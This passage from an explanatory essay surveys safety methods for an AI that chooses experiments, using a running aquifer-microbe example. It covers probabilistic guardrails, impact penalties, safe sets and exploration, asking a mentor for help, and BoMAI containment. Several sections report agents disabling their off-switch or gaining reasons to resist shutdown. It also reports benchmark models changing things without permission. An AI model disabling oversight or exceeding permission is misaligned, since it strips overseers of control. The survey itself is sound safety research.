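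Giving every far-fetched theory a veto would block almost everything, so their method keeps only reasonably probable ones. A theory stays in the cautious set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$ if its current probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the threshold on log-odds.) The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

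$$P(H\mid\tau^*)\le\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_\alpha}P(H\mid\tau)\qquad\text{if }\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ is its probability before the system saw any data. The bound holds at all times, even if the system's own choices affect what data it sees.

Suppose the microbe's 2 in 100 comes from a single theory with a probability of 2.5%, under which harm is 80% likely, while the other theories predict none. The average forecast is 2%, but the cautious forecast is 80%. Suppose also that the dye's 1 in 10,000 comes from a theory with a probability of 1 in 8,000, under which harm is also 80% likely. If the group accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails and assumes that the true theory started with a probability of at least 10%, it can set $\alpha$ at 0.004. The dye's alarming theory is too improbable to count at that setting, so the dye passes.

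To be protected even if the true theory started at 1 in 8,000, the group would need an $\alpha$ below 1 in 160,000. At that setting, the alarming theory counts, the cautious forecast for the dye rises to 80%, and the guardrail blocks both tests. Any $\alpha$ low enough to protect the group when the true theory starts out very improbable also allows equally improbable false theories to block experiments.

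Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simple game with ten possible actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. Over 10,000 games, a very small $\alpha$ made the guardrail reject almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards were low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed much like a simple average of the theories' forecasts, sometimes better and sometimes worse. These results only weakly support using the cautious method in practice, although its guarantee is still useful where a single failure would be intolerable.

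The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates in the game, so the experiment could not show what happens when it is missing, a case the guarantee does not cover. In the simplest setting, learning then converges on the candidates that best predict the observations. A theory in which the microbe stays harmless could perfectly fit every measurement from its first five years.

The 2026 design reduces this problem by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. Bengio and colleagues argue that this covers every known scientific model, so the true explanation should have some probability from the start. But a theory's starting probability falls exponentially with its length, and a real system would still have to find the right theory. The design also assumes that the mechanisms behind future events were at work in the past. This is reasonable for the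 chemistry of groundwater, but a new microbe could combine familiar mechanisms in a way that no past data reveal.

Even a perfect set of theories would not help if people had left a harm out of *H*. The guardrail can consider several interpretations of a rule, but people still have to write a rule that covers the harm under at least one of them. A rule written in 1971 for the lizards of Pod Mrčaru would probably have missed the gut valves, as would a list of tracked outcomes. A broad rule against any lasting change to either species would have covered them, but it would also have blocked many harmless experiments.

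## Penalising lasting change

An impact penalty lowers an action's score according to how much the action changes the world, so it can discourage harms that nobody has listed. An experiment that let the microbe settle in the aquifer would lose points even if nobody had thought of a way the microbe could spoil the water.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write such a score as

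$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The next state is $s_{t+1}$, the baseline state is $s'_{t+1}$, *d* measures how far apart these two states are, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein use the same form, and their baseline is a world in which nobody turned the AI on. They cap the reward but not the penalty, so the AI cannot make up for an enormous impact by doing its task extremely well.

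Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a vase in a robot's path and the eggs in an omelette. Going around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to make the robot avoid breaking it. The reward for making the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs.

### Two measures of change

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. It treats all irreversible acts alike, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking ninety-nine more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all possible states:

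$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

$|S|$ is the number of states, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can never reach *y*. A state adds to the penalty only if it is harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline.

The 2018 experiments used gridworlds, tiny simulated games on a square grid. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Either push makes the exact starting arrangement unreachable, so an agent with the simplest measure took the short route. An agent with relative reachability took the longer one, because a box in a corner rules out many more arrangements.

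Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* after taking action *a*, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. The goals need not include the one people care about, because a side effect such as spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In the gridworlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that escaped shutdown would become better able to do almost anything.

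Someone still has to choose what to measure. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats Armstrong's argument about an AI that measures impact by the mass it displaces. By that measure, a slight imbalance in the Earth's motion that shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years would outweigh the death of every human. The aquifer group's task is easier because it has to list the outcomes it tracks, but not every way an experiment might damage them.

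### Three baselines

The choice of baseline can create unwanted incentives. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent gains by preventing any change. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry customer, and agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. A system that used this baseline for the aquifer would gain by stopping the movement of pollution that the group wants to study.

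A baseline in which the agent never acted avoids this problem but can lead an agent to undo its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as impact. The agent can reduce that impact by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

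### Effects that appear later

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects if the penalty compares only the next state. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent now did nothing, so the breakage is part of the baseline and the agent is never penalised for it. A penalty on water quality would miss the microbe in the same way.

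The usual remedy is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The penalty compares the two futures some time later, when the vase has broken in only one of them.

Turner and colleagues showed the difference in a game where an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two time steps. An agent whose penalty covered only its immediate prospects disabled the switch. The penalty was small because the agent could have waited one time step and still disabled the switch at the next. If the penalty is calculated for a single goal, staying switched on, it is 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. An agent that simulated inaction up to the ninth time step did not disable the switch.

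The simulation has to run long enough to include the effect. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single moment, so they miss anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 method compares them at every later time step, but a permanent effect that begins after *k* time steps keeps only $\gamma^k$ of its full weight. Late effects can therefore count for almost nothing even if the simulation never ends. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, an effect that begins in five years keeps about one hundred-millionth of its weight when a time step is one day, and 95% when a time step is one year.

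Some failures remain even with a long simulation. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open a door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation after the door opens predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalised whether or not it later closes the door. Once it is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

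The same problem could arise with the aquifer. Suppose a test needs a borehole through a layer of clay that separates polluted water from clean water. The system would be penalised for the leak when it proposed the borehole, but would then gain nothing by proposing to seal the hole.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to the baseline in which the agent never acted, which gives it a reason to close the door. To keep the agent from also undoing its finished work, they suggested rewarding it for as long as the task stays done. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that these continuing rewards would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown, and they consider the problem unsolved.

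Assuming that the agent does nothing also distorts the comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent considering a jump cannot include its landing in the simulation, so a safe jump can look like a fall. A harmful action can also look harmless when doing nothing would be disastrous. If an AI is driving on a winding road, the baseline is a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the AI would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

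### Why a larger weight cannot repair a short simulation

Suppose the aquifer group scores each test by its bits minus a weight *w* times its impact. A simulation that covers decades gives impacts of 0 for the laboratory column, 0.05 for the dye and 1.0 for the microbe. These numbers measure change and not the chance of harm, so the microbe's is high because the microbe stays. The dye beats the microbe when

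$$1.2-0.05w>2.0-1.0w,\quad\text{or}\quad w>\frac{0.8}{0.95}\approx0.84$$

The dye beats the column when $1.2-0.05w>0.4$, or $w<16$. A wide range of weights therefore leads to the dye, so the group could misjudge the weight by a factor of ten without changing the result.

Now suppose the simulation stops after a few weeks, when the microbe has barely begun to spread, and shows an impact of only 0.1. The microbe then scores highest at every weight below 16, and the column scores highest at every weight above 16. At 16, all three tests score 0.4. The table gives the scores at three weights.

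| Weight | A, column | B, dye | C, microbe, full simulation | C, microbe, short simulation | Winner, full simulation | Winner, short simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.175 | 1.5 | 1.95 | C | C |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | −3.0 | 1.5 | **B** | C |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −18.0 | 0.0 | A | A |

Choosing the dye over the column gains 0.8 bits and adds 0.05 of impact, so the dye scores higher than the column at weights below 16. In the short simulation, choosing the microbe over the dye gains another 0.8 bits and adds another 0.05 of impact, so the microbe scores higher than the dye at those same weights. A larger weight penalises all simulated impact more heavily but cannot add impact that the simulation leaves out. The dye can win only if the microbe's simulated impact is above 0.1. If it is 0.2, for example, the dye wins at weights between about 5.3 and 16.

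This makes it dangerous to find the weight by trial and error. Designers could start with a weight so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the safe range between inaction and danger may be tiny or nonexistent. With the short simulation, if a group gradually lowered the weight from 20, the system would switch directly from the column to the microbe. Similarly, Turner and colleagues' short-sighted agent left the off-switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, and at those weights it never reached the goal.

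Giving caution absolute priority doesn't solve the problem either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that cannot observe everything, and ranks low impact strictly above usefulness. In the single-step version, the penalty compares the agent's beliefs just before and just after the action. If the aquifer group used this rule and measured only water quality, the dye would count as an immediate change but the microbe would not. The rule would therefore exclude the dye and select the microbe for the information it would provide.

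### Tests on current AI systems

The original measures are hard to use outside small games. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing all pairs of states. In the 2020 experiments, the exact version of a closely related method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to approximate this method still caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent without any such protection.

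Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language models. Weaker models rate each possible action, and the penalty is the total amount by which these ratings differ from the ones they give a cautious alternative. The penalty's weight rises after a violation and falls after a step without one. In a text adventure game with ethical choices, a player based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a violation rate of 21.5% without the penalty. With the penalty and a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In a programming test, stricter targets let through fewer deliberately flawed programs but left more problems unsolved.

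These results are good evidence that such a penalty can control visible misconduct. But they have little bearing on the microbe, because the method learns only from observed violations. If the group counted each release as clean until harm appeared, the weight would keep falling for five years. Overman and Bayati have a version that waits for delayed reports, but its guarantee covers the average rate of violations over a long run, and they acknowledge that it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

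*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a simpler penalty on AI agents that could do favours for one team at the expense of an absent one. Among favours designed as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, so part of the improvement came from doing less. The penalty applied to one named harm, so this is a weak test of the general idea.

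Side effects are still common without a penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, office tasks such as answering an email or moving a meeting. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, the model also changed something without permission. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), which is closer to the problem of choosing experiments, puts agents in simulated worlds where looking something up can permanently remove an option they need later. Earlier tests treated such lookups as wasted effort at worst.

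### Lasting benefits

Critics object that these penalties also discourage lasting improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that, while doing another job, discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. An impact penalty would give the AI a reason not to use it. In the aquifer example, a microbe that broke down the pollutant and then stayed would have much the same impact as one that spoiled the water.

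Changing the penalty's weight doesn't solve this, because the penalty measures how large a change is, not how good or bad it is. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes more waste but harmless waste. If the weight is very high, the AI shuts the plant down, and at any lower weight it may still produce toxic waste.

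One reply is to penalise only losses, as relative reachability does. A cleaner aquifer with more possible uses would then incur no penalty, but using the microbe would still be penalised because it makes a microbe-free aquifer unreachable. However, gains in the agent's own power would also go unpenalised. In a 2018 test with the never-acted baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off-switch.

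Designers can also add the benefit to the reward, as with the omelette. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that people can usually define the good they want much more clearly than all the harms they fear. Their simplest way to permit a chosen effect is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty, though they admit that this does not make the message safe. When an AI selects experiments, its message is the choice of experiment, so the exemption would cover the microbe.

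A more careful version exempts only an announced success. If an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, its owners can agree to announce whether that stock did best. The penalty then compares the world after a successful pick by the AI with the world after an equally successful random pick. The AI makes success more likely but gains nothing by changing the world in other ways. This could work for an aquifer if the announcement were that the water had stayed clean for ten years. It would fail if the group announced success as soon as it had its 2.0 bits, because a random choice that yielded 2.0 bits would also have released the microbe.

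Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each evaluates its impact as if the other were switched off. Neither coordinate alone is enough to deflect the asteroid, so each AI counts its own contribution as low impact, even though together they save the Earth. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other. It also ignores harm that arises only from the combination. If one AI chose a microbe and another chose the nutrient the microbe needed to survive, neither would be penalised for what the living microbe did to the water.

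Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a reason to ask people for advice. This seems the most practical response for experiments, because nobody has to define every benefit in advance. The group could review a microbe with an impact of 1.0 and approve it if the lasting change was the one it wanted. With the short simulation, the microbe's impact would be only 0.1, so the system might never ask for advice.

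## Requiring that a safe way back remains

A short simulation can still protect the long term if the group also checks the state in which the simulation ends. A few weeks after the microbe's release, the water would still be clean, but the group would have no reliable way to keep it clean. One possible rule therefore allows an action only if it ends in a safe set, a set of states from which some known policy can avoid harm indefinitely. (A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.)

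### A car that can still stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{20^2}{2\times5}=40\text{ metres}$$

where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. The car can still stop with 10 metres to spare. A computer now plans the next second and considers two options.

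| Next second | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Collision during the second | Ends in the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going at full speed | 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | No | No |
| Brake | 32.5 m | 15 m/s | 22.5 m | No | Yes |

If the computer checks only for a collision within the second, both plans pass. But if the car spends another second at full speed, it will then hit the wall at 10 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. The safe set is every combination of speed and distance in which the distance left is at least $v^2/2a$. If the plan must also end in this set, the computer has to brake instead of continuing at full speed.

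Braking reduces the distance left and the distance needed to stop by the same amount, so a car that starts braking with 10 metres to spare still has them when it stops. A car in the safe set therefore always has at least one permitted action. Repeating the check every second protects the car for as long as it drives, even though each check covers only the next second, because the stopping-distance formula, worked out beforehand, accounts for the rest of the stop.

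For the aquifer, this requirement avoids having to choose how far ahead to forecast. A check based on a one-year forecast of harm would allow the microbe, but requiring a one-year plan to end in the safe set would rule it out, because after a year it would still be alive and the group has no policy that reliably keeps the water clean. The system's score still covers only the current test.

### How safety carries over from step to step

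Engineers use the same idea in model predictive control, in which a controller plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. (COPEx replans in the same way.) To keep such a controller safe, they require each plan to end in a terminal set. For a plan of *H* steps from the current state $x_0$, the requirement is

$$x_h\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}\ \text{ for } h=0,\dots,H-1,\qquad x_H\in\mathbb{X}$$

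Here $\mathcal{X}_{\text{safe}}$ contains the states that respect the safety limits, and $\mathbb{X}$ is the terminal set. Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks*, set three conditions for a controller that learns as it runs:

1. Every state in $\mathbb{X}$ respects the safety limits.
2. $\mathbb{X}$ never loses a state as the controller learns more.
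3. From every state in $\mathbb{X}$, a known action leads to another state in $\mathbb{X}$.

These conditions ensure that a controller that starts with a safe plan always has one. Suppose the controller has a safe plan of *H* steps that ends in $\mathbb{X}$. After it carries out the first step, *H* − 1 steps remain. It can add the known action from the third condition to get a new safe plan of *H* steps that also ends in $\mathbb{X}$. The same argument applies at every later step. The controller can replace this fallback plan with a better one whenever one exists.

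The argument holds for any planning horizon *H*, including *H* = 1. It depends on correctly predicting where each action leads, which is easier for a car than for an aquifer.

### Exploring only where return is possible

A system that learns by exploring often does not know in advance which states are safe. Many standard methods assume that it can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, drop this assumption. The user chooses a home state $s_0$ and a safety level $\delta$, and the system may explore only if it could get home with at least that probability when somebody recalls it:

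$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{return to } s_0\mid S_T,\pi_r)\big]\ge\delta$$

$S_T$ is the state at the moment of recall and $\pi_r$ is the return policy. The average covers both chance and the system's uncertainty about how the world works.

The same return policy has to work in every world the system considers possible. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a way back certainly exists, but the system does not know which of two routes it is, so they count the outward trip as unsafe. Similarly, the aquifer group would have no reliable way back if it knew that one of two treatments would remove the microbe but not which one, and using the wrong one first would make the other useless.

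Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method therefore uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but this condition rejects some safe policies.

They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so a crater could trap it. They measured how much the rover reduced the entropy of its map, which is the same kind of quantity as information gain.

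| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even a strict return requirement more than doubled the information gained. But this benefit may not extend to the aquifer. The stuck rover could learn nothing more, whereas a group that ruins one aquifer can move to another and keep collecting information. An AI that scores experiments only by the information gained would therefore have little reason to adopt the requirement on its own.

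Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, separate safety from the ability to return. Starting from a set *S* of states already known to be safe, their algorithm may add only states in

$$R(S)=R^{\text{safe}}(S)\cap R^{\text{reach}}(S)\cap R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}(S),S\big)$$

Measurements at similar states must indicate that a new state is safe. The system must be able to reach it in one step from *S* and return to *S* through safe states. Among the states that could help enlarge *S*, the algorithm visits the one it is most uncertain about, then repeats the process.

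In a smaller simulation of Mars, this algorithm explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. Without the return condition, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path onwards. Without the safety condition, it crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

The aquifer group needs both conditions too. A proven way to remove the microbe would let the group restore the aquifer, but it would not cure anyone the water had already made ill.

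### Safe active learning

Turchetta and colleagues extended a line of work that began with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system, such as a robot's controller, without trying dangerous settings. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain how it works. SafeOpt needs at least one setting that people already know is safe. From the results so far, it calculates a cautious lower bound on the safety of every other setting:

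$$\ell_t(x)=\mu_t(x)-\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$$

Here $\mu_t(x)$ is the predicted safety of setting *x*, $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty of the prediction, and $\beta_t$ sets how conservative the bound is. SafeOpt tries only settings whose lower bound is above a threshold. Each result reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the permitted region can grow outwards from the starting point.

Safe active learning applies the same approach to choosing informative experiments. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, give the usual rule:

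$$\max_x\ a(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(z(x)\ge0\big)\ge1-\gamma$$

The system picks the experiment with the highest expected information *a*(*x*), as long as the safety measurement *z*(*x*) will be acceptable with probability at least $1-\gamma$. This closely resembles an experiment-selecting AI with a guardrail, but the rule does not require that a safe way back remains. As Turchetta and colleagues point out, in SafeOpt's setting the system can try any option at any time, whatever it tried before. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that people can restart, but not for an aquifer. If *z* were the water quality when the group recorded the result, the microbe would pass the safety check.

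Boca de Giuli and colleagues combine the search for informative data with a terminal set. Their controller runs a simulated heating network that supplies hot water to five customers, and plans two hours ahead in five-minute steps. A neural network predicts the heating station's power and the water temperature at the most distant customer. The controller starts with an accurate model of how the network's internal state evolves but poor estimates of how this state translates into power and temperature.

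While exploring, the controller collects data to reduce this uncertainty and still tries to keep costs down. It considers only plans that keep the whole range of likely temperatures and powers within the limits. It stops exploring once the best cost under cautious assumptions is close to the best cost under optimistic ones, because further learning would then bring little benefit.

In a one-day simulation, the controller explored until about 4 a.m. and kept the temperature and power within their limits throughout. Production cost €7,207.62, compared with €7,199.90 for a controller given complete information from the start and €7,458.89 for the usual practice of supplying water at a constant 80°C. Starting from poor estimates therefore added less than €8. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a system whose basic behaviour engineers already understand. A heating network also has steady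 states in which it can safely remain, and these can form a terminal set. No one can identify such a state for an aquifer with a newly released microbe.

### Where the guarantees fail in practice

A safe set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop from full speed. A computer still using the figure of 5 would let the car come within 40 metres of the wall at full speed, and the car would then hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

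Fiedler and colleagues identify two ways in which SafeOpt and related algorithms lose their guarantees. The first is setting $\beta_t$ by a rule of thumb. The theory prescribes a value for which the lower bound holds with high probability, but this value is often inconveniently large or hard to calculate. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced it, usually with a constant of 2, for which the theory gives no guarantee. Their simulations show that the true function can then fall well outside the bounds, even in fairly easy problems. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed their caution parameter at 2 in the Mars simulation, because the values in their theorem made the rover too conservative.

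The correct formula doesn't fully solve the problem, because it requires an upper limit on a measure of the unknown safety function's complexity. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a real system. When the assumed limit was too low, their simulations produced significant safety violations.

Their alternative, LoSBO, relies on two assumptions that engineers can check more easily: a maximum rate at which safety changes between neighbouring settings, and a maximum measurement error. If safety is well above the threshold at one setting and cannot fall quickly, nearby settings must also be safe. This is an improvement for machines, where physics or detailed simulations can supply the maximum rate. It is less helpful for living things, because a small genetic difference between two microbes could determine whether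 one spoils the water.

All these methods also need a safe starting point. For the aquifer, this could be the laboratory column and perhaps the dye. But we can learn little from these tests about what a self-sustaining organism does underground, so a cautious system might never be able to extend its safe region to include the microbe.

### Dangers that a system can learn only by meeting them

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the basic difficulty using a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has two possible actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can no longer choose the other.

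Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general result. They consider agents that are certain to end up behaving optimally in any environment that a computer could simulate. "Optimally" here means as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent stuck in a trap can still qualify. They also assume that the real environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever. The theorem then states that, for any event *E*,

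$$P(E\text{ happens or becomes inaccessible})=1$$

"Inaccessible" roughly means that after some time the agent can no longer cause *E*. If *E* is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for being so restricted that it cannot destroy itself.

The proof depends on showing that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it has tried some plan a hundred times with poor results. It still can't rule out a world in which the next attempt brings perfect rewards forever. An agent that gave up on the plan would never become optimal in that world, so it must keep trying. If every attempt has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of causing *E*, the chance of avoiding *E* through *n* attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

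The result matters for choosing experiments because two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore by maximising expected information gain. But the theorem concerns an unlimited future and an extremely demanding standard, which no laboratory has to adopt. An agent that weighs the risks of exploring against the benefits may reasonably stop exploring, although it is then no longer certain to become optimal. The aquifer group might then never find out whether the microbe is harmful.

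### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

A system can sometimes learn about a danger from someone who already knows about it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero.

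Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that give a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explored for themselves. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee is safe only when exploring, since it could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

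Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often an agent has to ask a mentor for help. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t$ of the action at step *t* is its chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, so the chance of avoiding one over all *T* steps is the product $\mu_1\mu_2\cdots\mu_T$. They first prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero, then in the worst case a catastrophe becomes almost certain as *T* grows, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. In that worst case, the situations the agent faces fall into so many unrelated groups that it has to guess in most of them.

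The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in an ordinary, harmless setting. The agent also has to be able to apply advice to similar situations:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is what the mentor would do in situation *x*, and *L* is a constant. If two situations are close, the mentor's action in one is almost as safe in the other. The agent mostly follows its best guess about the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor when a situation is unlike any in which the mentor recommended the action it would take. Under these conditions, the rate of asking and the extra risk relative to the mentor both approach zero.

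The share of decisions that prompt a question and the extra risk may both approach zero very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation and the system makes *T* decisions, the proven upper limit on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, and the upper limit on the extra risk shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. With ten numbers and 1,000 decisions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits are about 850 questions and an extra risk of 0.72. A real system might do far better, but the proof gives little assurance to a laboratory that will run only a few hundred field tests.

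The 2025 paper extends the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward. It covers environments with infinitely many states, where the agent cannot start again after a mistake.

Asking for help has an important advantage when harms are slow. The agent in the 2024 model learns from the mentor's answers and never observes the payoffs, so a five-year delay before harm appears doesn't mislead it. Overman and Bayati's penalty, however, weakens while nobody reports a violation. But the guarantee for the 2024 agent only compares it with its mentor. The agent might release the microbe if the mentor would, and nobody has long experience of a new microbe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application.

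### What the rule requires of the microbe

Suppose the aquifer group allows a test only if it has at least a 99.9% chance of being able to restore the tracked outcomes. Requiring certainty would rule out even the dye test. The laboratory column test passes. The dye test also passes, because waiting 30 days is enough to restore those outcomes in 99.99% of cases.

Without a means of removal, the microbe fails the requirement. If the tracked outcomes include which species are present, the group has no known way to restore them. If only water quality is tracked, the chance that the water stays clean or recovers is 98%, which is below the required level. The microbe would pass in this second case if the required chance were 98%, so the result depends on both the required chance and which outcomes are tracked.

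A proven means of removal could change the decision. If only water quality counts, a treatment that works 95% of the time is just good enough, because lasting harm then requires both the original harm and a failed treatment:

$$0.02\times0.05=0.001$$

This assumes the treatment works as well in the harmful cases as in the others. If the presence of the microbe itself counts, the treatment has to work 99.9% of the time.

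"Proven" also has to mean proven under the conditions in which the group would need the treatment, so a plausible future invention would not count. Killing a fresh culture in a flask would be weak evidence that the treatment could clear an aquifer where the organism had been growing for five years. Somebody would also have to be monitoring the water and still have the money to act.

Like a strict guardrail, the rule would block some worthwhile releases. But a safe set does not have to include the starting state. The car, for example, only has to be able to stop, not return to where it began. Similarly, if the group had strong evidence that the aquifer would stay healthy with the microbe in it, the release could pass without a way to remove the microbe. However, the best evidence would come from an earlier release, which the rule would have forbidden.

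## Containment, waiting periods and limits on total risk

The group could gather some of that evidence without a release by keeping the microbe in a sealed tank of groundwater and sediment for several years. This changes the experiment's setting but not the AI's score. A group can limit where an experiment takes place, how soon the next one may follow, and how much total risk its experiments may carry. Such limits can protect people even when the forecast of harm is wrong.

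### A sealed room

BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", is a theoretical design that combines containment with a limit on planning. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and developed it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each time step. The work comes in episodes of *m* time steps. In episode *i*, the AI tries to maximise

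$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\Big]$$

where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at time step *j* of that episode. Rewards in later episodes don't count.

The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer ends the episode and records a reward of 0 for every remaining time step. The door opens only after that, so the AI's rewards for the episode are final before anything it wrote can affect the outside world.

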